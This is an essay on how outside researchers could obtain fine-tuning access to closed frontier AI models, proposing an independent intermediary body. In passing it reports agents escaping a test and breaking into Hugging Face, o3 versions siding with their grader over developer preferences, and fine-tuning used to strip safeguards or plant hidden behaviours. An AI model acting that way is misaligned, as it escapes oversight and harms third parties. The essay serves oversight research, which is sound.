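Outside researchers who want to train a closed frontier model have no intermediary to apply to. The developer decides which models researchers can use, what they can do with them and for how long. Most access routes allow only querying (sending the model prompts and reading its answers). The routes that allow training mostly cover smaller or older models, and OpenAI is closing its training route.

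### What research on a model requires

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, wanted to know which kinds of access AI researchers need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers and sorted access into five categories:

- Sampling: sending prompts automatically and collecting the answers, ideally along with the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
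- Fine-tuning: training the model further.
- Inspecting: viewing the weights and the calculations the model makes as it answers.
- Modifying: changing those weights or calculations directly.
- Background information: knowing how the developer built the model and what data it used, and having "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Fine-tuning takes three forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies example prompts with the desired answers. With a custom loss function, the researcher also supplies the formula that scores the model's errors, and can use it to penalise a chosen behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely.

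In 2023, researchers could do many safety evaluations just by querying a model, though they preferred to fine-tune it first. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works inside, often also required inspecting and modifying the model. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviours that only the most capable models show, because they couldn't get suitable access to those models.

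Suppose a team wants to know whether training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The team would fine-tune one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, then ask both copies and the original the same unrelated questions many times. The original model must stay the same throughout, or the team can't separate the effects of its fine-tuning from those of a developer's update. To learn whether the training affects larger models more strongly, the team needs models of different sizes from the same family. It also needs to know how the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so it can tell whether its own training broke a safeguard or the safeguard was never there.

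Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" that give trusted researchers access to stable model versions, word probabilities, model families and at least supervised fine-tuning. No company programme described below offers all of these.

### Fine-tuning services for paying customers

Commercial fine-tuning services come closest to giving outside researchers training access, although they were never meant for research. A customer uploads examples and chooses a few settings, the company trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights, and the customer queries the result. Customers must follow the company's acceptable-use rules, but they don't have to explain a research question to a reviewer. A critic of the company can therefore use the service on the same terms as anyone else, for as long as the company offers it.

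OpenAI is shutting its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers and stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new training runs until 6 January 2027 and can use their trained models until OpenAI retires the underlying model. The timetable covers the self-serve platform, so OpenAI could still arrange training privately for customers it chooses.

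The models available for fine-tuning were already behind the frontier. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer wrote that customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. Both models date from April 2025. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for removal on 23 October 2026, which would end the reinforcement learning option before the platform closes.

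Google still lets customers train Gemini models on their own examples, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains, but it is harder to establish which models they can train. In *Allowlist request*, a customer asked Google for permission to train a Gemini 3.1 model because only the 2.5 models appeared as options. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news item from June, says Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite alongside the 2.5 series. If Google Cloud retired the 2.5 models in October 2026 as planned, only models from the lighter Flash line remain on that list.

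Anthropic's models have been the hardest for outsiders to fine-tune. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and the model it offered, Claude 3 Haiku, was Anthropic's most compact. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the same model, but an online model directory, *Claude Haiku 3*, gives its retirement date as 20 April 2026. Unless Amazon has kept it running or added another, the public can no longer fine-tune any Claude model.

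### Credits and fellowships

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers free credits for using their models, but the credits don't provide access to anything that ordinary customers can't use. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, valid for a year on any publicly available model, and reviews applications every three months. Academics, other research organisations and nonprofits that do research can apply. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities", according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Since the credits apply to OpenAI's public services, a university that has never fine-tuned an OpenAI model presumably can't spend them on training.

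Anthropic runs a programme that gives credits for research on AI safety and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but the credits don't cover nonpublic or experimental models. In 2024 the programme offered $1,000 and excluded fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers more, up to $50,000 per project, to scientists who use Claude as a tool, although biologists and chemists can't use Anthropic's Claude Fable models for professional work because of the risk of misuse.

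Even researchers who work closely with a developer's staff may not get to train its models. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months of safety research with mentors from the company. They also get about $15,000 a month for computing, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs. They can train an open model however they like, but their findings may not hold for Anthropic's own model, Claude.

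The fellowship is also a benign example of the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described. Anthropic selects the fellows and requires their projects to match its research priorities. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, so the company's choices affect which safety questions the field studies.

### Testing a model before release

Among outsiders, evaluators usually get the deepest access, to test whether a particular model is safe enough to release. This assurance work has different needs from open-ended research. An evaluator starts with a known danger, such as help with cyberattacks, and the developer can use the result to decide on a release. A researcher may want to study a behaviour nobody has thought to test, repeat the experiment on several models and publish the results whatever they are.

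Private evaluators include METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers and has focused on national security since 2025.

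*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels to describe what evaluators get, each combining access to the model with information about it.

At the first level, AL1, evaluators query the model and receive minimal documentation. This can reveal dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, especially if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests. But the model may do poorly only because the evaluators didn't find the right prompt.

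AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information about its training, safeguards and earlier test results. For example, evaluators may see the probabilities the model uses to generate each answer. A tester who sees only the answers may need thousands of queries to notice a harmful answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries, but a tester who also sees the probabilities can spot the risk much sooner. Sharing these probabilities can also expose trade secrets, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

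AL3 gives evaluators full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information about it. This probably allows the most accurate assessment, because evaluators can look for abilities that don't appear in the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues suggested AL3 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL1 for minor updates.

Frameworks differ on where fine-tuning belongs on this scale. Charnock and colleagues include it in their definition of full, "white-box" access. A later framework from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels but puts fine-tuning at AL2. Where it belongs depends largely on whether the evaluator sends examples to a service or handles the weights directly. A developer that promises "AL2 access" therefore may or may not mean to include fine-tuning.

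Time is often the tightest limit. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though some evaluators have had more than 20 working days. A team studying insecure code could probably complete a training run in a week, but would have little time to follow up on a surprising result.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties in the AI Act, promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code doesn't define "sufficient". It concerns evaluations of a model's risks, so it doesn't give universities a general right to run experiments.

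| Route | Who decides | Querying | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | OpenAI; closed to new customers | Yes | Yes, for active customers until 6 January 2027 |
| Google's fine-tuning service | Google chooses the models; customers apply no research test | Yes | Yes, supervised only |
| Claude through Amazon | Anthropic and Amazon | Yes | Only Claude 3 Haiku, if still available |
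| Research credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | The company | Yes | None beyond what the public service allows; Anthropic excluded it in 2024 |
| Anthropic fellowship | Anthropic | Yes | Mainly open models |
| Government institutes and private evaluators | The developer, by agreement | Yes, sometimes before release | Varies, and the terms are often private |

### RUSI's framework for secure access

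Developers have reasons other than protecting their reputation to restrict training. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, sets out the risks of each kind of access and rates the ability to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest. The project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers.

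That rating rests on four dangers they scored as high. An outsider with this access could plant a hidden behaviour in the model, remove its safeguards, use the altered model to cause harm, or keep changing it after permission has expired. Querying has only one high score, for getting round the safeguards. Reading the internals carries a greater risk of theft, because someone who can read the weights can copy them.

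The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They are also too broad to judge research fine-tuning by, because one score covers both a customer who sends examples to a service without access to the weights and an engineer who edits the weights directly. The customer can't copy the weights, and the altered model can be kept separate from the public one. The remaining danger is misuse of the altered copy, which a developer can reduce by limiting who queries it and deleting it afterwards.

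Access is much harder to control once a company shares a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues recommend fine-tuning in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system, with logs of each session and credentials that expire automatically. They would also have evaluators promise to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. These conditions are sensible for research too, but the developer is responsible for each safeguard, either alone or with the evaluator. The two even share the job of vetting evaluators, and no independent body settles their disagreements.

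The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators or open models. It also describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that goes beyond pre-release testing. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 to give vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive versions of its models. The scheme shows that a developer will relax its rules for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, but OpenAI does the checking itself and the scheme covers only security work.

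### The complaints of 2024

Many of today's restrictions were already familiar in 2024. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen worked for AWO, the agency that had drafted EDMO's code of conduct. They interviewed researchers and concluded that developers were acting as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited them or threatened them less. Some of their complaints apply less today, but the one about depth of access has become more serious.

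| Complaint in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies choose researchers through opaque processes, and knowing OpenAI staff seems to help | OpenAI publishes its criteria and says it emails every applicant a decision, but still selects by its own priorities |
| Large studies cost too much | Credits help with small ones; OpenAI's limit is $1,000 per application |
| Companies suspend the accounts of researchers who test safeguards | OpenAI still holds researchers to its ordinary usage rules, and they must appeal to OpenAI |
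| Good-faith safety testers lack clear legal protection | Apparently unresolved, as Hurel and colleagues still recommend such protection |
| Models change or disappear during a study | OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, but only a few weeks for some previews |
| Researchers can query and fine-tune, but rarely go deeper | OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning as well |
| The UK institute struggles to test models before release | It now tests many models, though sometimes in less than a week |

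Account suspensions have been an obstacle for researchers who test safeguards, because they have to try to make a model break its rules and automated monitors can't distinguish them from people with bad intentions. Midjourney, an image generator, closed several paid accounts of researchers who were testing whether it reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no refunds. A team that trained a model on insecure code could also be suspended, because its training data would look like an attempt to build a harmful model.

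Notice of a model's retirement helps researchers finish a study but doesn't let others repeat it. OpenAI plans to remove the original GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after that version's date. Peer review alone can take that long. YODA's users can return to their data for five years. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but a $1,000 grant is unlikely to cover that.

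Harrington and Vermeulen recommended an independent body to choose researchers and authorise their access. They thought an existing public body or an industry-funded organisation could do this voluntarily. But they had seen developers keep even the UK institute waiting, and suspected a law might be necessary.

### Bodies that do part of the job

The UK AI Security Institute checks what companies supply, though more narrowly than EDMO intended. It tests a model's abilities and safeguards and can compare the results with the developer's claims. It doesn't vet university researchers who want access, keep closed models for them to study or settle their disputes. It also depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released models without giving it early access. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries and wanted to know more about how the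 institute would run its tests. Google and Anthropic later allowed some testing before release.

A research intermediary would also have to check that academics receive the same model the public uses. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that a company might supply a slightly different version through a research channel. Regularly comparing the two could catch this, much as an outside figure exposed the gap in Facebook's data.

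Through the **National AI Research Resource pilot**, the US National Science Foundation, which also has a role in the US bill on platform data, reviews applications from American researchers and distributes computing and model credits donated by companies. In 2024, OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models such as GPT-4.

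In one arrangement, a public body chose who could use a company's model, much as Social Science One did with Facebook's data. The companies still decided which subjects researchers could study. Anthropic, for example, gave credits to ten researchers for projects related to climate change and excluded evaluations of Claude. Even with a fair review, researchers could not get access for questions the donor had excluded.

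OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has proposed a technical way for researchers to study a model while it stays in the developer's custody. A researcher first writes and tests the study's code on a mock model and mock data. The researcher then submits the code to the developer, which runs it on the real model and returns only the approved output. OpenMined's tools make custody by the company safer, but they don't determine who qualifies for access or what happens if the company refuses to run the code.

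EDMO objected that a similar design keeps researchers from seeing the data. That objection is weaker for a training experiment, since a team can practise on an open model and already knows its own training examples. But the developer would see a critical study's code before running it. Charnock and colleagues noted that secure enclaves, one type of privacy tool, still need all parties online at once, and that privacy tools probably have to become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large computations. Fine-tuning a frontier model would be a demanding use of these tools.

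Shared facilities let researchers study **open-weight models**, whose weights anyone can download, without involving the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a 2023 proposal for a National Deep Inference Facility, which would give researchers the hardware and software to study large models that they can't afford to run themselves. The project that grew out of it, based at Northeastern University, runs open-weight models and lets researchers inspect and alter their internal calculations remotely. The facility has custody of the system researchers work in, but it doesn't need a developer's permission or trade secrets, so most of the conflict that an intermediary is meant to manage doesn't arise.

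Open models are the better choice for many experiments, including a first version of the insecure code study. Researchers can't use them to learn how a particular closed model would respond, or to study behaviour that appears only in models more capable than any open one. For those questions they still need the developer's agreement, and none of these four bodies can hear an appeal if the developer refuses.

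## How an intermediary could handle requests to train a frontier model

### What researchers have proposed

In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues) proposed an independent body for research access to AI models, called a "foundation models review board". A developer would post a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it thought most important. Researchers would respond with two or three pages on their goals, the access and computing they needed, and their plan for ethical and security risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review each proposal. The board would then recommend whether to grant access, but the developer would make the final decision. Other researchers would be able to see if the developer had overruled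 the board.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wanted companies to give up more control, proposing that "the responsibility of access authorization be delegated to trusted third parties", such as universities, government bodies or civil society groups. Each organisation would get its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer to a company's service. It would decide which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse traced to them. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, the American programme that already distributes donated credits. They warned that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out those critical of them.

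Harrington and Vermeulen wrote that developers "should not be the final arbiter" of who gets privileged access. They recommended an independent body that could vet researchers, hand out credits and authorise access through a research API or an isolated system. Because they expected qualified experts to be scarce, they thought the body would probably have to be part of an existing organisation, such as America's National Science Foundation, the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute. They also wanted some researchers to have ongoing access, since monitoring a model over time is hard to divide into separate projects.

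Other work covers parts of the problem. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, described access through fine-tuning APIs as reversible, unlike the release of weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, lists secure infrastructure for outside scrutiny among its priorities.

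None of these proposals covers every step of handling a training request, from the first enquiry to the published paper. The hypothetical procedure below combines the proposals with practices from the social media and medical cases, and its figures are illustrative.

### A request to train a model on flattery

A university team wants to know whether training a model to flatter people also makes it less truthful about other things. The team writes 2,000 requests for feedback on poems, essays and business plans. It builds two training sets, one pairing each request with a gushing answer and the other pairing it with an honest one. It fine-tunes one copy of a closed model on each set, then asks both copies and the original model 1,000 factual questions unrelated to feedback.

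The team needs the honest set because any fine-tuning can make a model slightly worse. If the original answers 90% of the questions correctly, the honest copy 89% and the flattering copy 82%, then about seven points of the flattering copy's eight-point drop come from flattery and one from fine-tuning in general.

A wrong answer may also mean that the model has lost some knowledge. To check, the team asks each question twice, once neutrally and once mentioning that the user believes a particular wrong answer. If a copy answers the neutral version correctly but repeats the user's error in the other, it has not lost that knowledge. Because two training runs on the same examples can produce slightly different models, the team plans to train three copies on each set, six in all.

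#### The catalogue

The company publishes a catalogue of models and training options, which works like a codebook. For each model, the catalogue lists the exact version, the planned retirement date, the available training methods and what researchers can see after training, such as the probability the model assigns to each word. It also records whether the company has already trained the model to avoid flattery, because that could change how the model responds to the experiment.

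The company decides what to list in the catalogue, so the body also accepts requests for unlisted models and methods, as regulators do for data under the DSA. If the company refuses such a request, the body publishes the reason, as Vivli does for clinical trials.

#### The application

Before applying, the team tries the experiment on an open-weight model. Liang and colleagues thought preliminary results on smaller models would strengthen a proposal. These results would also expose mistakes in the training sets while fixing them takes little compute. The application then explains what the closed model could add. It includes both training sets, the test questions and the number of runs.

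In the European trial, researchers had to assess the risks of data they had never seen. The flattery team wrote its own examples, so the reviewers can read them all, but they can't yet examine the model that the training will produce.

#### Review of science and risk

Two scientists check whether the comparison is fair and whether the questions measure truthfulness. A third reviewer, who specializes in misuse, considers what the altered model could do and who might use it. The company can comment on whether the plan is practical and point out security problems, but it is not one of the reviewers, whereas it would have a seat on Liang and colleagues' board.

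The third reviewer is the main difference between this body and one that handles platform data. With platform data, the main danger is that someone identifies the people in the records, so reviewers focus on how researchers store the data and how much they receive. The flattery study contains no personal data, and any harm would come from the altered model and fall on people unconnected with the study. This body therefore needs experts on misuse, a second check after training, and the right to suspend access or have a copy of the model deleted.

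The reviewers rate this project as low risk. A flattering model could mislead someone who relied on its advice, but only the team will be able to talk to it.

#### The approval that opens access

The body would send the company a letter of approval. Under a contract the two had already signed, the letter would entitle the named researchers to a fixed number of training runs, much as the mock intermediary's letter gave researchers access to Meta's data in the European trial. Unlike Meta's, the contract would be public. The company could object only on security grounds and within ten working days. Access would last a year, with extensions if a result needed checking.

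The company's monitoring staff also receive a copy, so that their automated systems don't suspend the team for uploading thousands of misleading answers.

#### The training run

The team uploads its examples through the body, which passes them to the company's servers. The company trains the six copies, keeps the weights and separates the copies from its public service. The body keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If a dispute arises, the body can use the fingerprints to prove which examples it sent.

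The body also checks that the company has supplied the right model. It asks the research and public versions the same questions and compares the answers. It occasionally submits a test job with a known outcome, such as training a copy to end every answer with an unusual word. The test records in EDMO's proposed data pipeline audits would serve the same purpose.

Before the researchers can use the copies, the body's staff test each one with a standard set of dangerous requests. If training a copy to flatter has made it more willing to help with a cyberattack, the staff restrict access to it and tell the company, and the researchers have an unexpected finding to report.

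#### What leaves the system

The researchers take away answers, scores and records of the training, but no weights. Even answers can reveal information about a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that people have used ordinary API access to work out features of a model, extract its training data and train imitations of it. The flattery study needs 14,000 answers, because it puts two wordings of 1,000 questions to each of seven models. A limit slightly above that number would allow for some mistakes while leaving few extra answers that could be used to copy a model.

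The body's staff screen the exports for dangerous instructions and confidential material. They don't assess the team's conclusions, and the company doesn't see the exports before the team has written its paper.

#### Publication

The team publishes its results, the two training sets and the test questions. The company gets 30 days to point out any trade secrets or security flaws that the manuscript would reveal, but the body decides whether anything must be removed. If the study had revealed a way to disable the model's safeguards, the team would report it to the company and withhold the details for an agreed period. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual period for security flaws.

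A company would probably resist this part most. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Another person told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. An author and a company can't settle such an argument fairly between themselves, because the company controls the model.

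### Three designs for the body

In the flattery example, the intermediary reviews the project and passes the training jobs to the company. It could also take a smaller role, or hold the model itself.

| Design | What the company must concede | What the body can verify | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | A promise to train models for approved projects or explain publicly why it won't | The researchers, their plan and their training examples | Least: a small staff and paid reviewers |
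| Review and pass on jobs | A training allowance that the body distributes, and a permanent connection to its servers | Also which files the company received, whether test jobs work, and whether the research model answers like the public one | More: engineers, security staff, insurance and computing |
| Hold the weights | A copy of its most valuable secret and the software to train it | Nearly everything after delivery, but whether the copy matches the public model only by comparing answers | Most: specialised chips, constant security and engineers for each company's system |

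A body that **only reviews** requests could start quickly because it needs no technical connection to the company. The European trial's mock intermediary did similar work with one scholar and a group of outside experts. But the company could accept the body's verdict and then offer an old model, allow two runs instead of six or take four months to start. Social Science One also chose its researchers independently, and they still had to wait for the data. The body would also have no way of knowing whether the run went as planned.

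If the body also passes researchers' training jobs to the company, it can see these delays and publish them. It can also run its own tests, and researchers don't need a separate contract with each company. But it takes on new risks, because under Longpre and colleagues' plan, the organisation that holds the API keys is responsible for misuse. A small nonprofit couldn't pay for a serious incident, so the contract would have to limit its liability or the company would have to insure it. The company would still run the servers, so it could read the training files of a study it disliked.

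A body that holds the weights could keep a fixed copy of a model for years, let other teams repeat an experiment, and hide a critical study from the company until publication. Like Ofcom's repository model, it would be expensive and very attractive to attackers. Companies have shown no sign of accepting this arrangement. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the team that ran a recent test of Gemini knew of no case in which a developer had handed over readable frontier weights so that an outside evaluator could keep its test questions private.

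#### Hiding each side's secrets from the other

That test, in August 2026, suggests a compromise between the last two designs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit AI companies, wanted to examine a Google model without showing Google the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains Google's interest by comparing a model that has seen the questions to a student who has peeked at an exam, whose perfect score would mean nothing.

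The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Both sides first approved the code, and the hardware then confirmed that it was running this code before either side sent its encrypted material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see AVERI's questions or the model's responses. OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the process.

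An intermediary could use the same method to train a model without showing the company the training examples, but the test left several problems unsolved. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models, on a single chip. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The test also only involved asking the model questions, whereas training changes the model's weights, takes more memory and would require extending the protection across many chips.

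The chip maker measured the extra computing at under 5%. According to MINT Research, the main expense was legal agreements and code review. A permanent body could spread that expense over many studies by negotiating once with each company.

The second design is probably the best place to start. A company that already runs a fine-tuning service would have to change little except who can use it, and the intermediary would learn far more than it could from paperwork. The intermediary could move sensitive studies to enclaves once enclaves can handle training.

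### How many reviewers it would need

Regulators received 49 applications for platform data under Article 40(4) of the DSA by May 2026. If an AI intermediary received the same number and wanted three reviews of each, it would need 147 reviews. In the European trial, fewer than half of the experts approached were available. At that rate the body would have to send more than 294 invitations:

49 applications × 3 reviews = 147 reviews

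147 reviews ÷ 0.5 = 294 invitations

If only 40% of invited reviewers accepted, the intermediary would have to send 368 invitations to get 147 reviews. At four hours per review, the reading alone would take 588 hours, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person. That is manageable for a funded organisation, but not for a scholar with a full teaching load.

The harder problem is finding enough experts on misuse to carry out 49 reviews. Many people who know how fine-tuning can break a model's safeguards work for AI companies, receive money from them or hope to. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside AI companies from working at two companies at once. A similar rule for reviewers would shrink the pool further.

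The body could save work by keeping a paid panel of reviewers instead of recruiting new ones for every project. Liang and colleagues wanted researchers to link related proposals, such as the same study submitted to several developers, so that reviewers could coordinate. If the flattery team applied to three companies, the body would need to review the science only once. It could also let one reviewer approve a harmless variation on an earlier study.

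### Objections to training access

#### Theft and trade secrets

Under the first two designs, the weights never leave the company. The risk of theft is a serious objection only if the intermediary holds a copy of the weights, because thieves would then have a second place to attack.

Enclaves would reduce that danger but not remove it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of a system that uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages without Meta seeing them. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the system's privacy protection. A new nonprofit would be unlikely to do better on its first attempt than Meta, which has one of the world's largest engineering staffs.

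Trade secrets can also leak through the body's staff, who might learn which models a company is about to retire or how it trains them, then take a job with a rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, describes "clean teams", people who see confidential information but may not take part in competitive decisions. The body could add a waiting period before its staff join another developer. Reuters reported that AI companies have also discussed having their own employees watch evaluators work. This would work badly for research, because the company would learn of an unfavorable result as soon as the researchers did.

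Goyal and colleagues offer another way to bargain. They simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing it had. Queries and computing mattered more than seeing the internals for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but seeing the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer with another. A company that won't show its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer more queries instead. It couldn't make the same trade with the team studying flattery, because that team can't use queries to learn what a model would do after training it hasn't had.

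#### Harmful models

Researchers could produce a dangerous model by accident or on purpose. Reading the training examples in advance won't always prevent this. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers removed models' safeguards through companies' own fine-tuning services, using methods that are hard to detect.

This is why the body has to test each copy after training as well as review the training examples beforehand. The tests will miss some problems, so the safeguards around the copy matter as much. Only named researchers can query it, the system logs their queries, and the company deletes it when the project and any replication are over. A vetted academic under these conditions would pose less risk than many of the paying customers who have fine-tuned closed models.

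The reply is weaker for projects that deliberately train a model in a dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens, because even a well-guarded copy would be worth stealing. The body should send those requests to a government laboratory or turn them down.

#### Computing costs and retired models

The flattery study needs little computing. If each of the 2,000 examples contains 500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the company trains on the set three times, one run covers 3 million tokens. Six runs cover 18 million, while developers train frontier models on trillions. Reinforcement learning would take far more computing, because the model has to write many answers for every training step. With a yearly computing budget, the body would have to choose between one large study and many small ones, and publishing the budget would let outsiders judge whether the company was providing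 too little.

Keeping an old model available may be the larger expense. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) noted that researchers benefit from studying older models after new ones come out, but often lose access to them. If the company retired the flattery team's model halfway through the study, the team would have three copies of one version and three of another, and couldn't compare them.

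The company could promise in its catalogue to keep a model until two years after the last approved project finishes, to allow time for replication. Storing weights is cheap compared with reserving chips to run them, so the company could load an old model for only one week every few months and let researchers book time in advance.

#### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. AI companies could face legal trouble if they jointly decided which research an intermediary allowed, or learned about one another's unreleased models through it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a joint standards body, which would raise the same issue.

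An intermediary can avoid most of the risk under competition law by signing a separate contract with each company and keeping companies out of its decisions on individual projects. It would also keep each company's confidential plans from the others. Companies might still cite competition law as a reason to wait, as platforms cited the GDPR, so the intermediary should ask for their objections in writing before it spends years on a design. It could also ask a competition authority for guidance.

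#### Company money

Like other intermediaries, the body could draw on fees, grants or public funds. Even if a government paid every salary, the body would still need the companies' models and chips.

AVERI's funding policy shows how hard it is to avoid relying on AI companies for support. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from six firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor.

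For training access, the company could commit a fixed amount of computing for several years, and the intermediary would decide which projects use it. The company couldn't cut the computing for one critical study without breaking its contract. It could still decline to renew the contract, as UnitedHealthcare in effect did with the Health Care Cost Institute, and only a law would prevent that.

### Company programmes, government bodies and open models

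#### Dealing directly with the company

The best argument for letting companies control access is that they sometimes give trusted outsiders more than a new body could expect to get. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company gave independent evaluators secure access to early versions of its models. Outsiders have also studied training itself. In July 2026, Apollo Research published a study that involved fine-tuning intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the system grading it over its developer's preferences 87% of the time. An earlier version did so 40% of the time, MINT Research reports.

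OpenAI would be unlikely to give such material to every university that passed a review. Company staff also know their systems and can fix a failed run in an afternoon. For sensitive work on unreleased models, a direct arrangement may remain the only realistic option.

But the company also limits what researchers can investigate. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information, according to Goyal and colleagues. MINT Research adds that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which is what a researcher with training access would most want to study.

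In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published conditions for working inside AI companies, including freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). These conditions would protect the evaluators a company lets in, but would not help researchers who are refused access.

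#### A government body

A government institute can employ people with security clearance, and companies already trust some institutes with their models. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK's AI Security Institute for joint research. If Parliament or Congress required companies to provide training access, a public agency would probably have to enforce the requirement. An agency would also suit experiments too dangerous for a university.

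A security institute would be a less obvious choice for the flattery study, because it has reason to put weapons and cyberattacks first and might take years to reach a question about truthfulness. Researchers from other countries could be given the lowest priority. A study of whether a model favours the governing party would be awkward for the agency.

Companies might also distrust some of the hosts that Harrington and Vermeulen suggested. The EU's AI Office, for example, enforces the AI Act, so a company might fear that any experiment it allowed would be used as evidence against it. A publicly funded body with its own board and no power to punish companies would avoid this problem, and could still pass the most dangerous requests to an institute.

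#### Open-weight models

Most objections to an intermediary no longer apply if researchers use open-weight models, which they can keep and train without anyone's permission, though the risk of misuse remains.

The July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, signed by 235 companies, warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in open models, but the warning is still valid. It also implies that researchers can't find these failures by studying only open models.

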